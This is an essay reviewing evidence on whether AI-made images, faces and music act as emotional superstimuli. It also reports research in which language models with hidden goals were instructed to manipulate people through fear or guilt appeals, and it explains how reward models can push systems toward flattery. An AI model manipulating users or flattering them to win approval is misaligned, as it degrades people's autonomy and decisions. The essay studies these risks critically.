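# Does Generative AI Produce Emotional Superstimuli? The Evidence and the Risk of Manipulation

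## What a superstimulus is and how one would be recognised

A superstimulus, also called a supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that exaggerates some feature of a natural one and so draws a stronger response. The idea comes from experiments that the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen began in the 1930s on birds, fish and insects. Later writers applied it to junk food, pornography and television, and some now apply it to generative AI, which produces images, music, text and conversation on request. They worry that AI-made work may move or persuade people more than human-made work does, and that companies which train or select their systems by clicks, ratings or approval may push them towards emotionally intense output that manipulates people.

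It takes different evidence to show that AI work matches human work, exceeds it, or is a superstimulus. A listening test can show that AI music scores as well as a composer's, or better than the particular pieces it was compared with. Neither result shows that the music is a superstimulus, because ordinary good workmanship could explain the score.

### Tinbergen's gulls and eggs

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow beak, which prompts the parent to bring up food. Tinbergen showed newly hatched chicks cardboard models of gull heads with altered shapes, colours and markings, and recorded the pecks. In his 1950 study with Perdeck, the model that drew the most pecks looked little like a gull: it was a thin, pointed red stick with three white bands near the tip. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, studied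 the same response in a related species, whose chicks also peck faster at such a stick than at a parent's bill.

Barrett recounts in *Supernormal Stimuli* that birds which lay small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. Male stickleback fish ignored a real rival and fought a dummy whose underside was redder than any living fish's.

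Tinbergen's original data on gull chicks were less clear than the textbook account suggests. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that Tinbergen left his data sheets in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. The sheets for the experiment on patch colour showed a preference for a black patch over a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated it with both equal and unequal exposure. Red came first when the models were shown equally often, but not under Tinbergen's original schedule, because the chicks lost interest in the model they saw most. This confirmed Tinbergen's explanation, and unequal exposure could also reverse the ranking in a comparison of AI-made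 and human-made pictures.

### Why exaggeration works

The usual explanation is that the response gets stronger as a feature increases and has no built-in upper limit. In nature no egg is so large that the bird slides off it, so a preference for larger eggs was never selected against. The preference shows only when an experimenter makes an egg larger than any found in nature.

However, "no upper limit" is an idealisation. Ross-Smith describes such preferences as directional but not necessarily open-ended, and how far a response rises depends on the kind of feature. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on how animals respond to unfamiliar stimuli. When a stimulus became more intense, as when a sound gets louder, responses often kept rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli drew considerably stronger responses than familiar ones. When the amount of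 stimulation stayed constant but its arrangement changed, as when a light shifts in wavelength, responses peaked close to the familiar stimulus and were little stronger than the response to it. If people respond in the same way, a superstimulus is more likely to be found in loudness or colour saturation than in the choice of melody or subject.

A rival account starts from learning. Suppose that a pigeon gets food for pecking at a light of one colour and a punishment for pecking at a light of a slightly different colour. When the experimenter then tries other colours, the bird pecks most at one it has never seen, displaced from the rewarded colour in the direction away from the punished one. This is peak shift, which Hanson described in 1959. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*, a paper on how the brain maps stimuli, explains it with two bell-shaped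 curves, one of attraction centred on the rewarded colour and one of avoidance centred on the punished colour. In its simplest form the response to a colour x is

R(x) = exp(−(x − a)²/2s²) − k·exp(−(x − b)²/2s²)

where a is the rewarded colour, b the punished colour, s the width of both curves and k the strength of avoidance, between 0 and 1. At x = a the attraction curve is at its top and therefore flat, while avoidance is still falling with distance from b. The difference between them is still growing at that point, so the peak of R lies beyond a.

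The two accounts differ over where the bias comes from. An inborn bias should appear in a newly hatched chick, whereas peak shift requires training, and its direction depends on that training. Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the resulting patterns of response. A human superstimulus therefore need not depend on an inborn bias. Someone who has learned to prefer warmly lit portraits to flat ones might respond most to a portrait warmer than any they have seen. But people also reason about what they see, and *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* reports that peak shift in human learning emerges under conditions that hinder the use of rules.

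Even in gulls, the cause of the chicks' response to the rod remains unsettled. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled a parent's bill as a chick sees it from below. Ross-Smith tested this by showing 31 incubator-hatched chicks a model head in profile, a model of the head's underside and the rod, and found little support for it. She found some evidence that the rod resembles food, such as a worm, but could not rule out that the response is an accident of the chick's nervous system.

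Exaggerating a signal can also weaken the response to it. Biologists often cite the begging calls of cuckoo chicks as a natural superstimulus for the birds that raise them. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, a playback study with barn swallows, found that males fed their young less often when those calls were played at their nests.

### What researchers have shown in humans

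The best human evidence concerns infant faces. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, large eyes and round cheeks trigger the urge to care for a child. He called these features the baby schema. *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) reviews the experiments that followed. In the standard experiment, Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants to give them wider faces, larger foreheads and eyes, and smaller noses and mouths. Viewers rated these faces as cuter than the unaltered ones and felt more inclined to look after the child.

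That comes close to Tinbergen's result. However, *Mothers’ neural responses to infant faces*, a later study with the same technique, used the spread of measurements in real infant faces to guide its alterations. A face made this way may be unusually cute without falling outside the natural range. It shows that the features matter, but not what effect a face well beyond that range would have.

For food, findings in animals are harder to extend to people. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* found that rats preferred an intensely sweet drink to cocaine. The paper only speculated that sugary drinks act as superstimuli in humans.

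Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, goes much further. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and territorial defence evolved on the savannah, and that modern products now trigger them more strongly than anything there did. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, pornography, huge-eyed stuffed animals, television, video games and diatribes about menacing enemies, and she sees superstimuli as a driving force behind obesity and even war. But she says people differ greatly from Tinbergen's birds because they can recognise a superstimulus and override the instinct it triggers.

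In *Curb Your Darwinism*, a review of the book, Poe accepts that some instincts are poorly suited to modern life but objects to the standard of proof. Biologists can observe bacteria evolving resistance in a hospital, but nobody can observe the ancestral savannah, and nobody has found the brain wiring behind most supposed instincts. Poe therefore regards the explanations as sensible hypotheses. The objection has force. People may eat too many sweets for the reason Barrett gives, but also because their appetite regulation is faulty or because sweets are cheap, and popularity alone cannot show which explanation is right.

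### Measuring an emotional response

Gull researchers count pecks, but researchers who study people have to choose among several measures of affect, or felt emotion. They describe affect by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and its arousal, which is how activated or calm the person feels. Terror and boredom are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and boredom is low.

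The most common measure is a self-rating scale, often with nine points for each dimension and sometimes with cartoon figures instead of words. Self-ratings are the most direct evidence of valence, because only the person who had a feeling knows whether it was pleasant. But expectations can bias them. A viewer who believes a machine painted a picture may rate it lower for that reason alone, which is called a label effect. People also use scales differently, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants.

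Bodily measures avoid part of that problem but have other limitations. Pupils widen with arousal, whether a picture is delightful or horrible, but they also widen in dim light and during mental effort. A study that uses pupil size to compare AI-made images with photographs therefore has to match their brightness. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands of the hand become active, usually within a few seconds of the stimulus. It tracks arousal but does not show whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, and the response fades with repetition.

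The late positive potential is a slow wave of electrical activity in the brain that scalp electrodes detect from roughly 400 milliseconds after a picture appears. It is larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones, and researchers read it as a sign of sustained attention to something that matters to the viewer. Both pleasant and unpleasant pictures enlarge it, and a usable signal requires averaging over many presentations, so it is poorly suited to measuring one person's response to one image.

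The measures can give different results. Viewers in several studies rated the altered infant faces as cuter, but Kawaguchi and Waller report that one research group found extra activity in a reward area of the brain, while two studies by another group found no difference.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A strong emotional response does not show whether the influence behind it was fair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as the broad category, covering any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The paper defines an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts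 or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade that person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions.

Some writers use "persuasion" for any way of changing someone's opinion, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves it for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The broader sense suits experiments better, because a test that records a changed opinion seldom shows how the change came about.

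An appeal to emotion can be legitimate persuasion or manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction between influence that bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness and influence that counters reason by stirring a feeling the person notices but that contradicts their considered judgement. They also hold that relevant emotion belongs in good deliberation. A photograph of a real famine can both distress and inform donors, but an invented photograph that passes for real misleads them. They concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session.

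Google DeepMind researchers later turned these definitions into measurements in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). They separate process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked to a model with the hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third read information cards.

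In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first model's responses and 8.8% of the second's. Both models shifted beliefs more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the health study, however, the heavily manipulative version changed more minds than the other. The frequency of manipulative tactics is therefore an unreliable guide to their effect, and a changed mind is weak evidence of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot show whether manipulation caused the change.

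The same study shows why researchers need to measure separately whether people like a thing, are moved by it and are changed by it. In the health task, talking to the AI affected which food supplement people favoured, but the researchers detected no effect on whether they would give up part of their bonus for a trial of it. A horror film can raise arousal in a viewer who dislikes it, and a dull leaflet can change someone's vote. Responses can also differ in gull chicks. Ross-Smith cites an experiment in which chicks pecked vigorously at rods but stayed relatively silent, while they called to models of a parent's head. The rod was the stronger stimulus when measured by pecks but not when measured by calls.

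### Three tests

Three questions separate a superstimulus from work that is merely good, and a harmful superstimulus from a harmless one:

1. Is the response stronger than the response to strong human-made or natural examples, and not only to average ones?
2. Can researchers trace the difference to an exaggerated feature?
3. Does the response work against the person's own aims?

The choice of comparison can determine the result. If a researcher generates a hundred images and compares the best one with a typical stock photograph, the AI image will probably get a stronger response, but so would the best of a hundred photographs. A matched comparison, in which both items share the same content or purpose, removes some of this advantage. To support the claim of a superstimulus, the comparison must also include high-quality human work and give participants equal exposure to the AI and human items.

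Finding the feature that causes a response requires changing one feature at a time. Ross-Smith varied the rod's thickness from 1 to 12 millimetres and the number and width of its stripes, then added single features of the rod to a model head or removed them. The stripes had the strongest effect. An equivalent study of AI images would increase the intensity of a facial expression in steps, for example, and check whether the response keeps increasing beyond the range of real photographs. Features can also work in combination. Kawaguchi and Waller note that eye size alone correlates poorly with cuteness. Failing to isolate one feature therefore weakens the case for a superstimulus but doesn't refute it.

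The question about aims helps separate harmful responses from harmless ones. A bird that sits on a plaster egg wastes its effort because the egg can't hatch. A person who plays a sad song in order to cry gets what they wanted, however strong the song's effect. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly point out that people willingly seek out persuasion when they want help to lose weight or learn a skill. But someone who opens an app intending to spend ten minutes, stays for two hours and regrets it did not get what they wanted. Manipulation also doesn't require a superstimulus, since a false statement in plain prose can manipulate someone.

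### Reward models and training on human feedback

Tinbergen made his models by hand and guessed which features to exaggerate, but AI developers can automate the search with a reward model, which is trained to predict how people will rate or react to an output. Developers commonly build one by showing raters two answers to the same request, asking which is better, and training the model to score the preferred answer higher. It can then score any number of outputs that no person has seen, and developers can use the scores to choose among outputs or to train the system that produces them.

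A system could be trained to produce superstimuli through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system generates answers, a reward model scores them by predicted human approval, regardless of why people would approve, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If raters tend to prefer warmth or flattery, training can amplify both even if nobody asked for them. It can also move the system towards answers unlike those the raters judged, where the predicted score may keep rising after real approval has levelled off. Some companies add feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, and these users may be grateful, lonely or upset in a way that a paid rater is not.

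## Emotional photographs and their AI-made counterparts

Psychologists were measuring emotional responses to photographs long before generative AI. Their best-known collection, the International Affective Picture System, holds 1,182 photographs, including athletes celebrating, romantic couples, injuries and threatening animals, with published ratings of valence and arousal. Many date from the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers who need forty pictures on one theme often can't find that many. Several teams have therefore tried to make substitutes with AI. They wanted pictures that work as well as photographs, not superstimuli, but they compared the AI-made pictures directly with photographs.

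### Copying a photograph through words

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) built a library of 847 AI images for twelve emotional states and tested it in six studies with 2,470 people from 58 countries. Only the first study, with 589 people, included photographs.

For that study, the team chose photographs that had drawn strong reactions in earlier research and had ChatGPT describe each one. An image generator, usually Midjourney or Freepik, then made a new picture from the description. The new picture kept the photograph's subject but not the exact face, pose or lighting. Team members fixed faulty hands and faces, removed an extra medal from a winner's neck, and picked the images that best fitted each emotion.

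Each participant saw twelve photographs and twelve AI counterparts for four seconds each, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt each emotion. The table gives the average rating of the emotion the picture was meant to produce. Cohen's d is the difference in average rating divided by the spread of the ratings, and researchers usually consider 0.2 small.

| Intended emotion | AI images | Photographs | Difference | Cohen's d | Smallest noticeable difference |
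|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | +0.55 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Awe | 4.97 | 4.59 | +0.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | +0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0.45 |
| All twelve states | 4.75 | 4.67 | +0.07 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

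The last column comes from a second task, in which people saw matched pictures side by side and said which one affected them more. For the pairs that people called "slightly" different, the researchers calculated how far apart the earlier ratings had been. Compared with that gap, the AI advantage for amusement and awe is just large enough to notice, while the disadvantage for sadness, anger and disgust is too small. Behnke and colleagues offer these values as rough benchmarks, not cut-offs. On every measure in this task, people most often said that the two pictures had the same effect.

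Even the advantage for amusement and awe is less secure than it appears in the table. The study used 96 photographs, an average of eight per emotion, so a few weak photographs could produce a gap. The team found no reliable difference in the intended emotion or in valence when it fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual pictures. AI images scored higher on arousal, but by only 0.12 of a point, and both kinds of picture scored low (2.29 and 2.17 out of 7).

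Behnke and colleagues attribute the weaker negative images to safety filters. The generators would not produce images of visible injuries or, at first, milder scenes such as street fights. Later results fit this explanation. Using newer, less restrictive generators, the team made disgusting images of adults that averaged 5.72, above the 5.39 for photographs in the first study, although different people rated the two sets. If the explanation is right, the negative images were weaker because of company policy, not a limit of the technology.

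Behnke told Dolan (2026), in *AI can generate images that are just as effective*, that AI images are "already powerful enough to influence how people feel", which is also true of the old photographs.

### Pupils and brain waves

People could give two pictures the same rating even if their bodies respond to them differently. In *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded viewers' pupil size and brain activity at the University of Florida and also asked for ratings. They did not tell the 109 viewers, mostly students, where the pictures came from, which reduces the risk that labels influenced the responses.

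The team ran the experiment twice with different people. The first round paired 60 photographs with 60 AI pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the second paired 120 with 120 from a newer generator, Stable Cascade. In both rounds, software converted each photograph into text, which the generator used to make a picture. The team matched the brightness of all the images.

They then measured how clearly emotional pictures stood out from neutral ones, separately for photographs and AI pictures. The effect size r in the table ranges from 0 (no pattern) to 1 (a perfect pattern). For valence, it shows how well the pictures line up from pleasant through neutral to unpleasant. Alpha power is the strength of a brain rhythm that weakens when a picture engages the viewer.

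| Measure | Round 1: photographs | Round 1: AI | Round 2: photographs | Round 2: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence ratings | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Arousal ratings | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Pupil size | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Late positive potential | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Drop in alpha power | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The AI pictures produced the usual emotional pattern on every measure except pupil size in the first round. The pattern was mostly weaker than for photographs, and the difference was larger for pupil size and the late positive potential than for ratings. The pupil result improved in the second round, which used a better generator, but the researchers had also enlarged the pictures, shown them for longer and replaced a black background with a grey one, so the generator may not be the reason for the improvement.

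A weaker pattern could arise even if the emotional AI pictures moved people as much as the photographs did. In both rounds, neutral AI pictures produced a larger late positive potential than neutral photographs. Because r depends on the gap between responses to emotional and neutral pictures, a stronger response to the neutral ones lowers it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the neutral AI pictures were more engaging but don't know why. Odd details might hold viewers' attention, in which case the larger brain response would reflect puzzlement more than feeling.

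The copies did keep much of the emotional force of their originals. Across individual pictures, arousal ratings of the photograph and its copy correlated at 0.85 in the first round and 0.82 in the second. Preliminary brain scans of 28 people support this. In *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise a picture's emotional category from activity in the visual cortex. Software trained on responses to photographs also worked on responses to AI images, and vice versa. This shows that the responses were similar in kind, but not which were stronger.

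### Negative scenes written from scratch

Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, created images from written prompts rather than copying photographs. The prompts described negative scenes, such as a car hitting a person or a fallen tree trapping an animal, and neutral ones, such as a man asleep under a tree. Students in Hong Kong rated 160 of these images in one study and 200 in another. On nine-point scales, the negative images averaged 2.54 to 2.73 for valence and 5.10 to 5.24 for arousal, depending on the group of raters. The neutral images averaged 5.68 to 5.81 for valence and 3.16 to 3.78 for arousal.

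The researchers call these averages comparable to the published norms for photographs. However, the comparison is unmatched, because the students never rated photographs of similar scenes and the norms come from other people in other years. The valence question also began "This image is…", which invites viewers to judge the content, and they can call a picture of a car crash very negative without feeling much.

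The images were also far from the best that AI could make. The team used generators available in early 2024, some of which blocked gore, and accepted pictures that looked artificial because the experiment showed them only briefly. Thirty participants across the two studies remarked that the images were AI-made. The pictures still received ordinary ratings, which suggests that much of the emotional response to a picture comes from its subject.

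### Equivalence and the upper limit

Copying a photograph tests whether the copy produces the same response as the original. A perfect copy should, so a stronger response would be an unintended effect of something that the copying changed. Tinbergen would not have discovered the red rod by making more and more faithful models of a gull's head. To find out how strong a response AI images can produce, researchers would have to generate many candidates and keep those that people respond to most, as the studies of images optimised for a response do.

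Behnke and colleagues moved slightly away from copying photographs in their second study, where 74% of the images came from the team's own ideas for scenes that would stir strong emotion. Ratings of the intended emotion averaged 4.78, compared with 4.75 for the AI images in the first study. Relying less on the photographs therefore brought no visible gain, although different people rated the two sets and nobody selected the new images based on how strongly people responded to them.

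Other features of these experiments favored the AI pictures in some ways and the photographs in others. The generators are all more than a year old, and the earlier ones often distorted hands and faces, which probably weakened the AI pictures. But the researchers also discarded failures that an ordinary user would have received, which helped the AI pictures. The photographs were also selected, but many were old. A blurred picture of people in 1980s clothes may amuse viewers or make them nostalgic when it is meant to inspire awe or fear. The age of the photographs could explain the whole AI advantage for awe, and a test against recent work by good photographers would show whether it does.

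### AI-made faces

Behnke and colleagues noticed that every face in their images was highly attractive, and they struggled to generate one that was not. Attractive faces cannot explain the result for awe, since the awe images typically showed no people, but they raise the question of whether AI exaggerates faces.

In the best-known early study, published in 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 223 people to rate the trustworthiness of 128 faces from 1 to 7. Some faces were real and others came from StyleGAN2, a program trained to make faces that a second program cannot distinguish from photographs. Lancaster University titled its announcement *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, but the difference was only 7.7%, or roughly a third of a point if real faces scored near the middle of the scale. Still, the difference was unintended, since StyleGAN2's training rewarded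 realism and not trustworthiness.

Later work found that people often take AI faces for real ones. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports a test of 664 people using faces made with StyleGAN3, the successor program. Participants with typical abilities identified only 31% of the fakes, while guessing would have caught half. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to faces that viewers already know.

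AI and real faces differ more in attractiveness than in trust. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, matched 32 AI faces to 32 real ones by age, colouring and facial structure. They removed hair and accessories, converted the images to greyscale and showed only the inner face. Their 54 participants rated the AI faces 4.58 out of 7 for attractiveness and the real ones 3.55. The reported d of 1.31 is not comparable with the d of 0.29 for amusement, because it was calculated from each person's average ratings, which vary less than single ratings. In rating points, the attractiveness gap is about twice as large as the amusement gap.

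The same participants may have found AI faces more familiar without remembering them better. Each trial of the memory test showed a face from earlier in the experiment beside a new one. Overall, participants recognised 72.9% of the AI faces and 66.6% of the real ones, but the AI faces did better only in mixed pairs. When both faces were AI-made, people chose correctly 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% when both were real. In mixed pairs, they chose correctly 79.8% of the time if the earlier face was the AI one and 58.2% if it was the real one. In those pairs, they therefore mistook a new AI face for one they had seen about twice as often as a new real one.

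The gap was much larger when researchers asked AI for an ideal smile. In *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT pre-treatment photographs of three patients' teeth and the instruction "Make a realistic perfect smile". On a scale from 0 to 100, 288 people in Brazil rated the results 78.8 for attractiveness, against 37.9 for photographs of the same patients after real treatment. Dentists also preferred the AI smiles, and most viewers thought they were real. However, the study had only three patients and compared a requested ideal with ordinary results from one clinic. A human retoucher given the same instruction might have done as well.

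### Whether an average face can be an exaggeration

Dunn, White and colleagues found in *Too good to be true* that AI faces tend to be unusually average. That seems to be the opposite of exaggeration. Tinbergen's rod was thinner and redder than any gull's bill, whereas an average face has a nose of ordinary length and eyes an ordinary distance apart.

Yet a face can also be extreme by being unusually close to average. Suppose that 100 independent measurements describe a face, each given as the number of standard deviations from the population average. A typical real face then lies about √100 = 10 units from the average face, because small differences add up, and almost no real face lies closer than 7. A generated face at a distance of 5 would have no unusual feature, but it would be more average than almost any real face. Real facial measurements are correlated, which weakens this effect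 but doesn't remove it.

Averageness and symmetry could therefore count as exaggerated features, but unlike redness or size, they have a limit, since a perfectly symmetrical face can't become more symmetrical. This fits Ghirlanda and Enquist's finding that responses to a changed arrangement peak near the familiar stimulus, while responses to greater intensity often keep rising. An idealised smile may combine both kinds of feature, since teeth can't be straighter than perfectly straight, but a generator can make them whiter than any natural tooth.

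A very regular face can also arouse suspicion. Dunn's team found that 36 people with exceptional face-recognition ability were better at spotting AI faces than 89 others. The university news article *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Lachlan Gilbert, 2026) reports that the exceptional group was more sensitive to averageness and symmetry. These qualities usually make a face attractive, but they helped this group recognise fakes.

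### Applying the three tests

The first test is whether AI work beats strong human work. The emotional scenes come closest to a fair comparison because the photographs had already proved effective. AI images matched them overall and slightly beat them for two or three pleasant emotions. The face studies report larger advantages for AI, but they used faces from a research database and patients from a clinic for comparison. None of them included professional portraits of models, which photographers also light, select and retouch to look ideal.

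No study has traced a stronger response to one exaggerated feature, which is the second test. *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance*, another orthodontic study in which AI images scored higher than photographs, suggests symmetry, smoothness and balanced proportions as causes, but AI images differ from photographs in all of these at once. Gilbert and colleagues propose generating series of pictures in which one element, such as social threat, increases in steps. Researchers could use the same method to move a face gradually towards the average and see where attractiveness stops rising.

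The third test is whether the response works against the viewer's own aims, which ratings of feeling or attractiveness don't measure. The orthodontic images might do this, because a generated smile isn't limited by bone, gums and bite as real treatment is. A patient who chooses treatment because of such an image may therefore be disappointed with a good result. Fake profiles are a different problem, since a stranger who trusts one because its face looks real would be deceived just as well by a plain face that looked equally real.

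## AI-made music for film clips and relaxation

In the picture experiments, AI mostly reworked existing photographs. Music researchers have instead given generators a description of a scene or mood, which leaves more room for exaggeration. Two experiments compared the AI music with human compositions. In one, AI soundtracks scored slightly higher than human film music on arousal. In the other, listeners judged one human piece much better than AI music at conveying energy, but judged another human piece no better at conveying calm.

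### Fourteen clips with three kinds of soundtrack

In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people in Barcelona 14 video clips of up to 23 seconds each. The clips ranged from an ice cream advertisement to a film of a girl covering facial bruises with make-up. Each person saw every clip but heard only one kind of soundtrack, so no participant could compare AI music with human music directly.

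To prepare the soundtracks, the team had ten other people watch the clips in silence, rate their valence and arousal, and suggest keywords. For the human-made version, ChatGPT searched a database of 110 film music excerpts for the one with the closest published emotional ratings. For one AI version, ChatGPT turned the keywords into a detailed prompt for Stable Audio, a music generator. The prompts for the other AI version came from the emotional ratings alone. The team generated one track per prompt, looped or trimmed the music to fit, and equalised the volume to within a decibel.

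| Average | Human film music | AI from keywords | AI from emotional ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 |
| Self-rated arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Self-rated valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 |
| Skin impedance (thousand ohms) | 345 | 439 | 287 |
| Fit between music and video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| Familiarity of the music (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

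In the team's tests, both AI groups had wider pupils and higher arousal ratings than the human-music group, but valence did not differ. Earth.com covered the study under the headline *AI soundtracks stir stronger emotions than music composed by humans* (2025). *AI-generated music is more exciting, according to a UAB study* (Valls, 2025) also presented greater arousal as the main result. *Scientists discover our bodies react differently to AI-generated music* (Petrova, 2025) was more careful and reported similar feelings but different bodily responses.

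The researchers concluded that the music's origin "does not affect the emotion elicited in the viewers", but that claim is too strong. They based it partly on how many people in each group chose the same emotion for a clip, which was 70% to 74% in all three groups. Groups can have the same level of internal agreement even if each group chooses a different emotion. The lack of a detectable difference in valence also doesn't prove that the soundtracks had equal effects.

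### Why the arousal result is weak

The bodily measures of arousal conflict. The group that heard AI music made from keywords had the widest pupils, which suggests the highest arousal of any group. But it also had the highest skin impedance, which suggests the lowest arousal, because arousal raises skin conductance and so lowers impedance.

The wider pupils may also reflect effort rather than emotion. Fišer and colleagues suggest that the AI music may have been harder to process because it sounded less familiar. The human excerpts followed film conventions that most viewers know. The AI tracks may have held attention because they were slightly strange, as may also have happened with the neutral AI pictures.

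The choice of music may also have favoured the AI tracks. Stable Audio made a new track for each clip, while the human-made music was the nearest match among 110 excerpts written for other films. Viewers thought the keyword-based tracks fitted the videos best and the tracks made from emotional ratings fitted worst. Fit can't explain the whole result, because the tracks made from emotional ratings received the highest arousal scores. A fairer test would have a composer write music for each clip, and the team plans to work with composers in future.

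The statistical analysis also has a problem. Each person rated 14 clips, and someone who finds everything exciting will give 14 high ratings. The team compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes that the observations are independent. The paper doesn't mention averaging each person's ratings, and its results suggest that the team treated every rating as if it came from a different person.

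One can check this from the test statistic, H. It is roughly the share of all variation that lies between the groups, η², multiplied by one less than the number of observations, n:

H ≈ η²(n − 1)

For arousal, the published averages and standard deviations imply an η² of about 1.5%. With 88 independent observations, H would be about 1.3, well below the 6.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 88 × 14 = 1,232 observations, it would be about 18, close to the reported 16.0. For skin impedance, the reported H is 71.4. If each person counted once, an H that large would require almost no overlap between the three groups, but the standard deviation within each group is about as large as its average.

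Treating repeated ratings from the same person as independent inflates H by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Such differences can be large. In ratings from 124,394 listeners in 189 countries, Mehr (2026, *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions*) found that individual listeners and particular songs mattered far more than the listener's country.

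In the relaxation music study described below, ρ was about 0.2 for ratings of felt emotion. If ρ were the same here, the factor would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, and H for arousal would fall from 16.0 to about 4.5, which is no longer significant. This correction is rough, and a full reanalysis of Fišer and colleagues' public data might still find a difference.

The pupil result is even less certain. Under the same lighting, one person's pupils can easily be a millimetre wider than another's, and the paper describes no adjustment for resting size, so chance differences between groups of about 30 people could produce a gap of 0.18 mm. The reported standard deviations of between 6 and 7 mm are also impossible, because pupils range from about 2 to 8 mm. Either the measurements or the reporting must contain an error.

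Even if the arousal difference is real, it is only about half a point on a nine-point scale, and the average ratings for the AI music are near the middle. The team also equalised the volume, which made the comparison fairer but meant the experiment couldn't test loudness, one of the features most likely to produce a superstimulus.

### Calm and upbeat tracks written to the same brief

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Exploring Listeners' Perceptions of AI-Generated and Human-Composed Music for Functional Emotional Applications*, studied music meant to calm or energise listeners. In September 2024, 152 people recruited online listened to four instrumental tracks of about a minute each, two for each purpose. Each pair contained one human composition and one track from the AI music generator Suno, made to the same written brief. The calm brief, for instance, specified soft piano and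 ambient synthesisers. The researchers used Suno's first output.

Myndstream, a wellness music company with a stake in the result, supported the study with a gift to the MIT Media Lab, where Lecamwasam works. Its in-house composers made the human tracks, its head of music wrote the briefs, and it employed Ray Chaudhuri. To limit the conflict of interest, Lecamwasam collected and analysed the data independently. The arrangement did allow Suno's music to be compared with work by specialists in this kind of music, which is a stronger comparison than an old excerpt picked from a database.

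After each pair, listeners chose the track they preferred and the one that better conveyed the intended mood. The table totals the choices of all listeners. Listeners not counted in a row chose neither track or gave an unclear answer.

| Pair | Preferred AI | Preferred human | AI more effective | Human more effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 92 | 49 | 69 | 69 |
| Upbeat | 64 | 83 | 34 | 110 |
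| Both pairs | 156 | 132 | 103 | 179 |

Overall, the AI tracks won 51% of the preference choices and the human tracks 43%, but the human tracks led on effectiveness, 59% to 34%. *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*, the MIT Media Lab's own announcement, presents this as evidence that human music elicits the target emotions better even when listeners prefer AI music.

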